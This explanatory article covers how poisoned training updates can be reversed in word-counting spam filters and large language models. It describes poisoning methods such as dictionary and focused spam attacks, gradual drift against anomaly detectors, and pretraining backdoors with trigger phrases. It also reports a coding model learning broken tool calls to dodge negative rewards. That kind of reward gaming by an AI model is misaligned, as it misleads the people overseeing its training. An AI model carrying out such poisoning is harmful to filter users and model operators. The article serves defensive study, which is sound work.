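# Undoing poisoned updates in spam filters and in large language models

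## What is a poisoned update, and what counts as reversing it?

A poisoned update is a change to a deployed machine-learning model caused by training data that someone supplied to harm the model. Any system is at risk if it keeps learning after release from material that strangers can write. Email spam filters have learned this way since the early 2000s, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chat and coding assistants, now train on their users' conversations and votes. An early case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that updated itself from its exchanges with users. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

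Most operators cannot switch their system off, so they want to remove the damage and keep the system. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the system stores. Operators can retrain a spam filter on recent mail with little computation, but a behaviour planted in a language model can persist through later training.

### What a filter and a language model store

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used the open-source filter SpamBayes for their experiments in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes stores only the number of spam and legitimate messages it has trained on and, for each word, the number of each that contained it. It uses these counts to score each word. If s is the share of spam that contains the word and h the share of legitimate mail that contains it, the raw score is s / (s + h), which is 1 for a word that occurs only in spam and 0 for a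 word that occurs only in legitimate mail. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, since a few messages are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of a new message's most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message spam above 0.9, legitimate up to 0.15, and unsure in between.

Suppose a spam filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 20 of the spam messages and 200 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is the share of spam containing it divided by the sum of its shares in spam and legitimate mail, which is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 0.09. An attacker then sends 180 junk messages that all contain "invoice", and the filter trains on them as spam. The share of spam with the word rises to 200 in 1,180, and the score rises to about 0.46. The attack changes this score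 through only two counts, the number of spam messages containing "invoice" and the total number of spam messages, so anyone who still has the 180 messages can reverse the change by subtracting them from both.

Operators retrain their spam filters regularly because mail changes over time. Nelson and colleagues assume they do so weekly. An attacker needs no special access to the training set, because anyone can email the victim. Where the labels come from users' reports, attackers can falsify those too. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts by spammers between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

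A language model has no such ledger. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, using calculations that depend on numbers called weights. There may be billions of weights, and together they hold what the model has learned. Each training example changes many weights slightly, and the next example changes the same weights again. No weight belongs to a particular document, and the finished model contains no separate record of what each document contributed.

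Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next token of text gathered largely from the web. The later stages, together called post-training, make the model usable as an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of good example answers. Preference training uses judgements of answers, such as raters' comparisons or users' thumbs up and down, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or a second model rewards the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent.

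Outsiders can influence each of these stages. Anyone can publish a web page, and NIST adds that attackers may be able to buy domains that a published dataset lists as sources and replace their content. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

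Ordinary users can influence preference training by voting on a model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it comes up. A few hundred such interactions, mixed into ordinary feedback, led a model to repeat the falsehood in quite different contexts. The model was small, with 7 billion weights. In the tests with made-up facts, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, probably a much larger share than one user of a popular assistant could supply.

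Some developers now complete this loop quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on users' reactions, which arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. daily.dev, a site for programmers, reports five hours between new versions. A language model on that schedule updates more often than a spam filter retrained weekly, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be how often they update.

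### Kinds of poison

An update is poisoned only if someone corrupted it deliberately. According to daily.dev, Composer at one point learned to make broken tool calls because they spared it negative rewards, but this came from an unintended flaw in the reward scheme. Attacks that don't alter the training data also fall outside the definition. For example, a spammer might disguise a message to get it past the filter, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls an exploratory attack. This doesn't change the filter, so there is nothing to reverse.

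Some poison degrades a model's overall performance. For example, if an attacker sends the victim spam containing the words of an English dictionary, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it blocks so much legitimate mail that people stop using it.

Poisoning can also target only one kind of message. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has learned to treat the harmless messages as legitimate, it is likely to let the advertisement through.

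A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted one in language models by adding documents to the pretraining data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. Planting the backdoor took 250 such documents, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

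Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, so the attack success rate was the percentage of triggered texts in which it switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when the text contained no trigger or only a similar-looking one. An attacker wants all of these rates to be high, because the model then looks normal to a tester who does not know the trigger.

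### Four ways back

Poison washes out when it fades through ordinary later training, without anyone acting to remove it. Many filters learn from a fixed length of recent mail, called the training window, so old messages, including poisoned ones, drop out as new ones arrive. A language model's weights have no such window. Further training on data that contains no poison, called clean training, changes the weights, but operators can find out only by experiment whether a given backdoor survives.

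Rollback restores an earlier version of the model. For a language model, this is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The operator must have kept a checkpoint and know that it predates the poison. Rollback also discards everything the model has learned from honest data since then.

Retraining without the poison keeps the legitimate data. The operator deletes the harmful examples and trains again, either from scratch or from a checkpoint that predates the poison. This requires identifying those examples first and, for a large language model, paying for another training run.

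Unlearning aims at the same result for less money. It changes the trained model directly so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. In SpamBayes, this means subtracting the counts that the data added. In language models, a common method is to train the model against the unwanted examples, which makes it less likely to produce their content. NIST uses the term more broadly, counting retraining as "exact" unlearning and calling methods that adjust the existing weights "approximate".

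### Two standards of success

A poisoned update counts as reversed under a weak standard when the bad behaviour no longer appears in tests, and under a strong standard only when the model matches the one that would have existed without the poison.

For a filter that counts words, a match means equal counts, since the same mail always gives the same counts. Neural networks need a looser definition because their training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, which compares probabilities. Suppose D is the full training data and S is the part to remove. For any set R of possible models, the probability that retraining on D without S gives a model in R may be at most e^ε times the probability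 that the unlearning method gives one, plus δ. The same must hold with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities, so no test can tell their results apart. Larger values allow the probabilities to differ more. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) also describes an easier target, which requires the final outputs to match those of a retrained model but allows the weights to differ.

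The invented mailbox shows how a model can meet the weak standard and fail the strong one. Suppose the operator notices that one supplier's invoices are landing in the spam folder, and trains the filter on 50 of them as legitimate mail. The supplier's name and product words now score close to 0, so its invoices get through and the filter passes a test on them. But "invoice" still scores about 0.42, when it would score 0.08 in a filter trained on the same 50 messages and none of the poison, so another supplier's invoice may still land in the spam folder.

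Backdoors widen the gap. If the poison contained two triggers and the developer has found only one, training the model to answer normally after the known trigger can reduce that trigger's attack success rate to zero while the other still works as before. A model retrained without the poisoned documents would have learned neither trigger.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the published work on unlearning for language models has passed only the weak kind of test. A typical benchmark asks about the deleted material and counts a failure to answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses every question scores well. Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing the question, fine-tuning the model a little more, or just storing its weights at lower precision. The strict kind of test requires a retrained model for comparison. TOFU, one of the benchmarks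 Yoon and colleagues examine, includes one, but several later studies used TOFU without it.

Even so, the weak standard is sometimes enough. NIST observes that poison that degrades overall performance usually shows up in the accuracy figures operators already monitor. After such an attack, a filter whose error rates have returned to normal has probably recovered in every respect its users care about. Normal error rates are very weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, because the attacker designed it not to affect them. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) nonetheless proposes focusing on a model's outputs, while acknowledging that the retrained model is the field's "de facto gold standard".

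The strong standard also has a weakness, because it depends on a complete list of the poison. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular examples, which they call untraining, from removing the whole behaviour those examples represent. The two coincide only when the list contains every example of the behaviour. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found 250. Retraining without those 250 satisfies the formal definition, with S as the documents found, but leaves the other 250 in the data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a working backdoor.

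None of the four methods undoes harm that occurred while the poison was active. If a filter sent a company's bid to the spam folder and the deadline passed, retraining the filter does not reopen the tender. Insecure code that a poisoned assistant suggested remains in the programs of users who accepted it, and leaked data stays with whoever received it. Even after repairing the model, the operator has to track down these cases separately.

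## How does a spam filter forget poisoned mail?

A filter that counts words has forgotten a message once the message no longer contributes to its counts, either because it has dropped out of the training window or because the operator has subtracted it. Both methods can return the counts to exactly what they would have been without the attack, but waiting for a message to drop out of the window can take months. SpamBayes is one such filter, and it uses its counts to label each message.

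### From word counts to a label

Let P(w) be the raw score of a word w, s / (s + h), where s and h are again the shares of spam and legitimate mail that contain it. A word that has occurred in one spam message and nowhere else has a raw score of 1, so SpamBayes mixes the raw score with the preset value x, the score of an unknown word:

f(w) = (c·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (c + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and c is the weight given to x, measured in messages. If x is 0.5 and c is 1, a word found in one spam message and no others scores 0.75, and a word found in 99 spam messages and no others scores 0.995.

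The most informative words in a new message are those with scores farthest from 0.5, and the filter ignores any word scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. It multiplies the scores of the remaining n words and calculates H, the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product. It calculates S the same way, using 1 − f(w) in place of each score f(w). This calculation, known as Fisher's method, uses the chi-square distribution. In a message full of spam words, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0. The message score is I = (1 + H − S) / 2, which the filter compares with its two thresholds, 0.15 and 0.9. If the evidence on both sides is equally strong, H and S are equal, so the score is 0.5 and the label is "unsure".

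Nelson and colleagues point out two properties of these formulas that help an attacker. The words in an attack message do not affect one another's scores, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding another word to the attack message therefore never weakens an attack meant to block legitimate mail, and the ideal attack message contains every word the victim might receive.

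### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

The dictionary attack approximates this ideal. Nelson and colleagues tested it on the TREC 2005 corpus, which contains 92,189 messages based on email from Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack messages labelled as spam, and measured how much of the remaining legitimate mail the filter misclassified. They repeated the test on ten splits of the mail. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it includes slang and misspellings that people use.

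With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues do not say whether this figure includes messages marked "unsure", which they consider nearly as bad for the user. The attack was also larger than its share of messages suggests, because each message was so long that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

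The focused attack needs much shorter messages because it aims at one email or one type of email. For example, a contractor who wants the victim to miss a competing bid could send spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. The researchers tested this attack on an inbox of 5,000 messages, using 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets and sending 300 attack messages per target. When the simulated attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word of the target, the label changed for 60% of the targets. With a 50% chance per word and 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

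A partial guess works because the attack sharply raises the spam scores of the words it includes and only slightly lowers the scores of the words the attacker missed. Those scores fall because the attack adds to the total number of spam messages but not to the missed words' counts.

Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the poisoned counts and changing the filter's thresholds. They trained the filter on half the mail, scored the other half, and set new thresholds where the scores best separated spam from legitimate mail. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. The poison had pushed the scores of spam and legitimate mail too close together for new thresholds to separate them.

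There is less evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the published tests and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". In one of these tests, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to spam, which cut a filter's precision (the share of messages labelled spam that really are spam) from 84% to 67%. When the SpamBayes paper appeared, Mason wrote to the project's mailing list that he had not seen spammers use that kind of attack in the four years since the 2004 test (*interesting paper*, 2008). The large campaigns against Gmail that Bursztein described used false "not spam" reports instead.

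### Waiting for the window to move on

Suppose a training window holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A supplier's name appears in 5 of the legitimate messages and in none of the spam, so its raw score is 0. An attacker sends 101 messages containing the name, and the filter trains on them as spam. The name now appears in 101 / 5,101 of the spam, or about 0.0198, and in 5 / 5,000 of the legitimate mail, or 0.001. Its raw score rises to 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.001), or about 0.95.

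The table shows how the name's score changes as the attack messages leave the window and the counts from clean mail stay the same. Smoothing uses x = 0.5 and c = 1. The last column shows the label of a legitimate email that contains ten words with the same history as the name and no other telling words.

| Attack messages left | Raw score | Smoothed score | Label of the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.95 | 0.95 | spam |
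| 51 | 0.91 | 0.90 | spam |
| 14 | 0.74 | 0.72 | spam |
| 13 | 0.72 | 0.71 | unsure |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | unsure |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | legitimate |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | legitimate |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | legitimate |

Removing half of the attack messages barely changes the email's score. The filter keeps sending the email to the spam folder until 88 of the 101 attack messages are removed, and restores its original label only when two are left. Once all 101 are removed, the counts are the same as before the attack, and so are all the scores the filter computes from them.

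The delay comes from the scoring formula. When the two classes are about equal in size and no real spam contains the word, the raw score is roughly a / (a + g), where a is the number of attack messages with the word and g the number of legitimate ones. The word becomes neutral only when a has fallen to g, and for a rare word this means that almost all the attack messages must be gone. The attack does little harm to common words. A word in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages has a score of 0.09 before the attack, and the same 101 attack messages raise it only to 0.23. Most of the damage from a dictionary attack is therefore in rare words, where it also lasts longest.

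How many days this takes depends on the size of the window and how the attack was spread over time. If the mailbox receives 1,000 messages a week, a window of 10,000 covers ten weeks. An attack that arrived within one week stays at full strength until that week reaches the end of the window, then disappears all at once. If the attacker spread the messages evenly over ten weeks and then stopped, half of them would still be in the window five weeks later, and the email in the table would keep going to spam for nearly nine weeks after the attack stopped.

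Retraining more often does not shorten the recovery, because the length of the training window determines when old mail stops counting. The weekly retraining that Nelson and colleagues assume determines how soon new mail starts to count. They do not require a window, and their victim may retrain on all email ever received. They also did not follow a filter after an attack had ended, so the recovery in the table is inferred from the scoring rule and an assumed window, not measured.

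Many filters have no such window. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, distinguish filters that keep past messages and drop the oldest from filters that update the model with each new message and then discard the message. They describe the second kind as the usual design. Such a filter never removes what it learned from poisoned mail, so later mail can only dilute it. If the supplier's name keeps appearing in one in a thousand legitimate messages, its score falls back to 0.5 only after the filter has learned from about 100,000 legitimate messages and as many spam messages, which would take almost four years for someone who receives 1,000 messages a week.

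### Subtracting a message

The operator of such a filter can subtract a message from the counts at any time, no matter how much other mail the filter has learned since, because sums do not depend on order. In *Un-classify an email message* (Nygard and Peters, 2003), a SpamBayes developer who was asked whether learning a message could be reversed replied that the maths is "exactly reversible" and that the program has both a learn and an unlearn function. In the example above, 101 subtractions take the supplier's name from 0.95 to 0 within moments, which meets the strong standard of reversal.

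Two other open-source filters with similar learning methods offer the same function. SpamAssassin combines a word counter with hand-written rules, and the manual for its training tool, *sa-learn*, lists a "forget" command. The program records which messages it has learned and under which label, so it can reverse the right entry. Bogofilter has one option to undo training as spam and another to undo training as legitimate mail. It keeps no such record, so if the operator undoes a message that the filter never learned, the counts still go down.

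That can do new damage, and so can programming errors. Hammond (2002), in *spambayes classifier.py,1.61,1.62*, fixed a fault in SpamBayes that raised the count of legitimate messages when one was unlearned, instead of lowering it. An early version of SpamAssassin also let users forget the same message repeatedly, lowering the counts each time, according to SpamAssassin's *You can forget messages you haven't learned*. The developers fixed this in version 2.53. An operator can check for such errors by comparing the counts after subtraction with those of a filter trained from the start on the clean mail, since the two should be identical.

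Forgetting an attack message is also different from correcting its label. Correcting a label subtracts the message from one class and adds it to the other. This works for an ordinary misfiled message, but after a dictionary attack it would poison the filter in the opposite direction. A word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 spam messages and in no legitimate mail has a raw score of 1. If the operator relabels 101 dictionary messages as legitimate, the score drops to about 0.34, and the word then helps spam that contains it pass the filter.

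To subtract poisoned mail, the operator has to know which messages belong to the attack and have copies of them, because the filter's counts do not show which words arrived together. SpamBayes deletes its copies of messages after seven days by default, according to Meyer's *Training for ever or not* (2003), so an operator who discovers an attack after that needs copies kept elsewhere. The Bogofilter FAQ recommends keeping a collection of training mail so that users can rebuild the database. SpamAssassin can also save its whole database to a file, which the operator can later restore to roll back the filter.

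Even a complete list of the attack messages may not be enough to repair a filter that trains on its own decisions. In an optional mode, Bogofilter classifies each message and immediately learns it under the label it chose. The Bogofilter manual warns that errors made this way accumulate until someone corrects them by hand. If a dictionary attack causes such a filter to mark 200 real invoices as spam, the filter also learns the invoices as spam, and subtracting the attack messages leaves those 200 errors in its counts. SpamAssassin avoids this loop because, when it trains itself automatically, it uses the verdicts of its hand-written rules rather than those of its word counter.

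### Expiring old words

Some filters delete old words to save space, but unlike a training window, this does not limit the filter to recent data. SpamAssassin stores up to 150,000 words by default. Above that limit, it deletes the words that have gone unused for longest, until the database is down to roughly three quarters of the limit. A word counts as used when it occurs in a newly learned message or helps to classify one. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, running this clean-up every month does not leave only a month of data, because the most important words never expire.

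This is the wrong rule for poisoned words. A dictionary attack does harm through words that occur in the victim's legitimate mail, and the filter renews a word's date each time the word helps to misclassify an email. Dictionary words that nobody sends to this victim do expire, but they were harmless. The attack could even push out honest data, because a hundred thousand new words would take many databases over the limit. The filter would then delete rare words from older, honest mail first, since the new words have the latest dates.

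Expiry does work against an attack that Graham-Cumming devised. He sent a filter spam messages whose only text was one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". Each message raised the total number of spam messages, so the share of spam containing each real spam word fell, and so did that word's score. It took 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. Graham-Cumming notes that purging rarely seen words defeats the attack, since the random words never occur again. If a filter divides by the number of messages, the purge would also have to lower that total, or the shares would stay too low.

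The developers of SpamBayes ran into the same difficulty and left expiry out. The program had originally stored the date it last used each word. Peters explains in *ageing out database entries* (2003) that training adds whole messages, so expiry should remove whole messages too, which requires a database of messages as well as the database of words. If the program removes single words, the message totals no longer match the word counts. Peters also gives a practical reason against expiry in *aging information* (2003). A few dozen old acquaintances wrote to him about once a year, in short messages that looked rather like spam, and header clues from two years earlier still helped the filter recognise them.

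One SpamBayes user did build expiry by message. In *Semi-results for TOE, TOAE, and expiry*, Popiel removed each message from the training data after 120 days, so the filter relied only on mail from that window. When the filter trained on everything, expiry left accuracy about the same. When it trained on almost everything, expiry made it noticeably worse after about 250 days, and by day 418 it was unsure about 3% of the mail, compared with 1% without expiry. Popiel suspected that the cause might be a growing excess of spam over legitimate mail in the training data. These are preliminary results from one person's mailbox, but they suggest that a training window can reduce accuracy somewhat even when nobody is attacking.

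When its store of words grows too large, Mozilla's mail filter halves the counts, so that old training has half the effect of new training and words with a count of 1 disappear. If it rounds down each time, a word with a count of 101 from poisoned mail loses it after seven halvings. Counts from clean mail shrink at the same rate, so the word's score improves only as new clean mail comes in at full weight.

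### How often large providers retrain

Operators have a reason to retrain even if they never suspect an attack, because a filter trained on old mail makes more errors. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on one month of a user's mail and tested it on a later month. They measured error as the chance that the filter gives a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. This was 0.02% when the training mail came from the month just before the test, and 0.2% when it was about six months old.

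*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), a short workshop paper from Google, reports that the source and content of a spam campaign can change hourly, so the filter must learn online, meaning continuously as messages arrive. Gmail keeps running totals of spam and legitimate mail from each sender and turns them into a reputation score, which changes very quickly in some circumstances. A separate learning system uses very large training sets to infer rules for recognising abuse. The paper gives no retraining interval for those rules, and the weekly schedule that Nelson and colleagues assumed for an organisation running SpamBayes is little evidence of how often Gmail retrains.

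The two parts of Gmail's system would also recover differently. Both rely heavily on users' reports, so false reports can affect either one. The sender totals are counts, so if Google identified a batch of false reports, it could subtract them just as SpamBayes subtracts a message. The rule learner used a method related to logistic regression, which fits each feature's weight while taking all the others into account. No report adds a fixed amount to those weights, so Google would have to refit the rules without the false reports.

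## When does poison in a filter fail to wash out?

The supplier's name in the earlier example recovered because the attacker stopped sending mail and the filter learned from later mail that was labeled correctly. If either condition fails, poison can stay in a filter no matter how often the operator retrains it. A short training window makes a filter forget old mail quickly, but it also makes the filter easier to poison.

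### A short window is easier to poison

The clearest analysis of this trade-off covers a detector simpler than a spam filter. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. The program represents each request as a point in space, averages its training points, and flags any new point more than a fixed distance from that average. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning from new points.

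The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that now lies outside the radius. The attacker can add points but cannot change existing ones. The best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the average to the malicious request. The detector accepts the point, and the average moves slightly towards the request. The accepted region moves with the average, so the attacker can place the next point a little farther out.

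The size of each step depends on how many points the detector keeps. If it starts with n points and never discards any, the kth attack point brings the total to n + k and moves the average by 1/(n + k) radii. After i attack points, the average has moved at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the detector always keeps exactly n points, each step is 1/n radii and the total is i/n. For n = 1,000, shifting the average by 2 radii takes at least 6,389 attack points if the detector keeps every point and 2,000 if it keeps only n. Shifting it by 3 radii takes at least 19,086 and 3,000, respectively.

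The result i/n is exact for Kloft and Laskov's average-out rule, under which the detector stores only the average and each new point replaces 1/n of it. Their oldest-out rule, which discards the oldest point, is the ordinary training window. Their update formula implies that an attacker needs fewer points to shift the average under the oldest-out rule, although they treat the two rules as essentially equivalent. The average-out rule removes part of the current average, which the attacker has already moved, while the oldest-out rule at first removes clean points that were keeping the average near its original position. Under the oldest-out rule, a shift of 2 radii takes only about 1,160 attack points.

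The update rules also determine how the detector recovers, though Kloft and Laskov did not calculate this. Suppose the attack stops when the shift reaches 2 radii, and the detector then learns only from clean points whose average is the original one. Under the average-out rule, each clean point multiplies the shift by 0.999, so the shift halves after about 693 points. Under the oldest-out rule, the shift is gone after 1,000 points, when the last attack point drops out.

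| Memory | Attack points for a shift of 2 radii | Clean points until half the shift is left | Clean points until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, starting from 1,000 | 6,389 | 7,389 | about 140,000 |
| 1,000, average-out | 2,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1,000, oldest-out | about 1,160 | about 620 | about 970 |

A detector with unlimited memory is the hardest to poison and by far the slowest to recover. It also cannot follow legitimate changes in traffic, so Kloft and Laskov recommend a large fixed memory as a compromise. With a fixed memory of size n, if n is ten times larger, the attacker needs ten times as much poisoned data and the detector takes ten times as long to recover.

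These recovery times assume that the detector accepts the clean points. Kloft and Laskov also assume this in part of their analysis, but they call the assumption "rather artificial" and later drop it. If the detector can reject clean points, a large shift can be permanent. All the clean points lie within one radius of the original average, so after a shift of 2 radii they are all at least one radius from the new average. The detector then flags practically all of them, and if it learns only from points it accepts, nothing pulls the average back.

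Such a detector would also raise an alarm at almost all normal traffic, which an operator would notice. Kloft and Laskov use these false alarms as a safeguard. When the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit, the system loads a safe earlier state and pauses learning. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless interruptions.

### An attacker who keeps sending

In these calculations, the attacker controls all new data until the attack ends. In practice, clean data also arrives during the attack and pulls the average back. Suppose a fraction v of the new points comes from the attacker and the average has shifted by D radii. An attack point moves it forward by 1/n, and a clean point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected shift never exceeds v / (1 − v). An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the average by at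 most 0.11 radii, and a shift of 2 radii would require two thirds of the data.

The memory size n affects how quickly the shift approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. The shift remains while the attacker keeps sending, because new attack points replace the old ones that leave the memory.

A small shift in a filter's accepted region can be enough to let an attack through. Kloft and Laskov tested a formula for the share of traffic an attacker must supply to cause that shift, using 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave 15.2%, and simulated attempts succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Even 5% of the traffic may be hard to produce on a busy site.

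An attacker needs far fewer messages to keep a rare word poisoned in a spam filter, because few legitimate messages contain it. In the earlier example, the filter had a ten-week window of 10,000 messages, and the supplier's email went to spam as long as at least 14 attack messages remained in the window. An attacker could maintain that number by sending three messages every two weeks, in a mailbox that receives 2,000 messages in that time. Each attack message would drop out after ten weeks, but new ones would replace it, so the supplier's email would keep going to spam.

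Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, point out that an attacker who does not know when the operator retrains can simply inject the poison several times.

### Drift that never looks abnormal

One defence is to train only on data that the detector does not flag, but an attacker can get around it by changing the data in steps small enough to pass. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines this attack on detectors for industrial plants. These detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal sensor readings and reconstruct them. A large difference between a reading and its reconstruction triggers an alarm. The operator retrains the network regularly because pumps, valves and processes change over time, but uses only readings that triggered no alarm.

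Kravchik and Shabtai first reported that such a detector withstood all ten relevant attacks in recordings from a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported a different result for seven simulated attacks on the same plant. In each, the attacker falsifies a tank's reported water level so that the plant's controller lets the tank overflow or run dry.

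The simpler of their two methods starts from normal readings and tries readings halfway between those and the planned false ones. If these trigger an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector trains on them and the attacker takes the next step from there. In the main results, the method hid six of the seven attacks when the detector processed 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, and all seven when it processed only two. It needed between 1 and 39 stretches of false readings. Longer sequences of readings and a lower alarm threshold made the detector harder to poison. For one attack, the researchers found a threshold below which the poisoning no longer worked, but too low a threshold causes false alarms.

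In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any false reading. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai still consider very slow attacks impractical, because normal changes in the plant would make the poison ineffective and a human operator would be more likely to notice the attack. They did not test this. Their experiments ended once the detector accepted the attack, so they do not show how long the poison would have lasted.

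There is some reason to expect the poison from a hidden attack to fade. The attack must leave the detector's response to normal readings intact, since false alarms would give it away, so the detector continues to accept normal readings and train on them. By contrast, the centroid detector that had shifted by 2 radii rejected all its clean data and could not recover by itself.

### Filters that learn from their own verdicts

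A spam filter that trains on its own decisions can remain poisoned after every attack message has left the window. Suppose the filter in the supplier example trains on each message using the label it assigned, as Bogofilter can. The supplier writes once every two weeks, so its name occurs in five legitimate messages per window. Then 101 attack messages arrive in one week. They contain typical spam words as well as the supplier's name, so the filter labels them as spam without the user's help. From then on, it also labels the supplier's emails as spam and trains on them with that label.

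Ten weeks later the attack messages have dropped out of the window, along with the supplier's older emails, which the filter had learned as legitimate. The supplier's name now occurs in no legitimate messages and in five learned as spam, all of them genuine emails from the supplier. The name has a raw score of 1 and a smoothed score of 0.92, so without any further attack, an email with ten such words still goes to spam, and the filter learns that one as spam too.

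Only correct labels from outside can break this loop, and one correction may not be enough. If the user marks one of the five emails as legitimate, the name's smoothed score falls to 0.75, which still sends the next email to spam. After four corrections, the score falls to 0.25 and the next email reaches the inbox.

In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tested how easily an attacker could start such a loop. Their target was mail from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their login details. They trained Bogofilter on messages from the Enron collection and wrote 50 attack messages of 115 words each, alternating words from genuine Helios emails with words from typical spam. After training the filter on each attack message, they tested it on 12 genuine messages from four invented elections.

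In some cases, fewer than 50 attack messages raised a genuine message above Bogofilter's default spam threshold of 99%, even when the filter had trained on the whole Enron collection. The experiment assumed that the victim marks every attack message as spam, as a careful user would, since the messages are spam. Jonker and colleagues note that if Bogofilter trains on its own classifications, it can process the same number of messages without the user.

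### Mistakes that users do not see

Users correct some mistakes much more reliably than others. They can easily see spam in the inbox and mark it with one click, but they can easily miss a legitimate email in the spam folder, particularly if they were not expecting it. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2007 that Gmail users rarely felt the need to check their spam folder, and took this as a sign of the filter's precision. But if poison sends legitimate mail to a folder that users rarely check, the filter may receive few corrections. Poison that blocks legitimate mail is therefore likely to last longer than poison that lets spam through.

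In the voting example, the failure can go unnoticed. A voter cannot vote without the login details, and Helios does nothing further if someone never votes. The attacker can spread the messages over a long period, and the victim may delete them after marking them as spam. Jonker and colleagues conclude that the attack may leave no visible trace on the victim's side, so there may be no messages left to subtract when someone suspects it. They suggest that users put the election's address on a list of senders the filter always accepts, or that officials announce by text message that the login details have gone out, but these measures only get the mail through and don't repair the filter.

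Poisoning can do more harm in a filter shared by many users. Jonker and colleagues did not test the attack on Gmail because it might have taught the shared filter to block real election mail for other people, and they would have had no adequate way to reverse the effect. They suspected that an attacker could poison such a filter by sending mail only to the attacker's own account and marking it as spam.

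### False reports against shared filters

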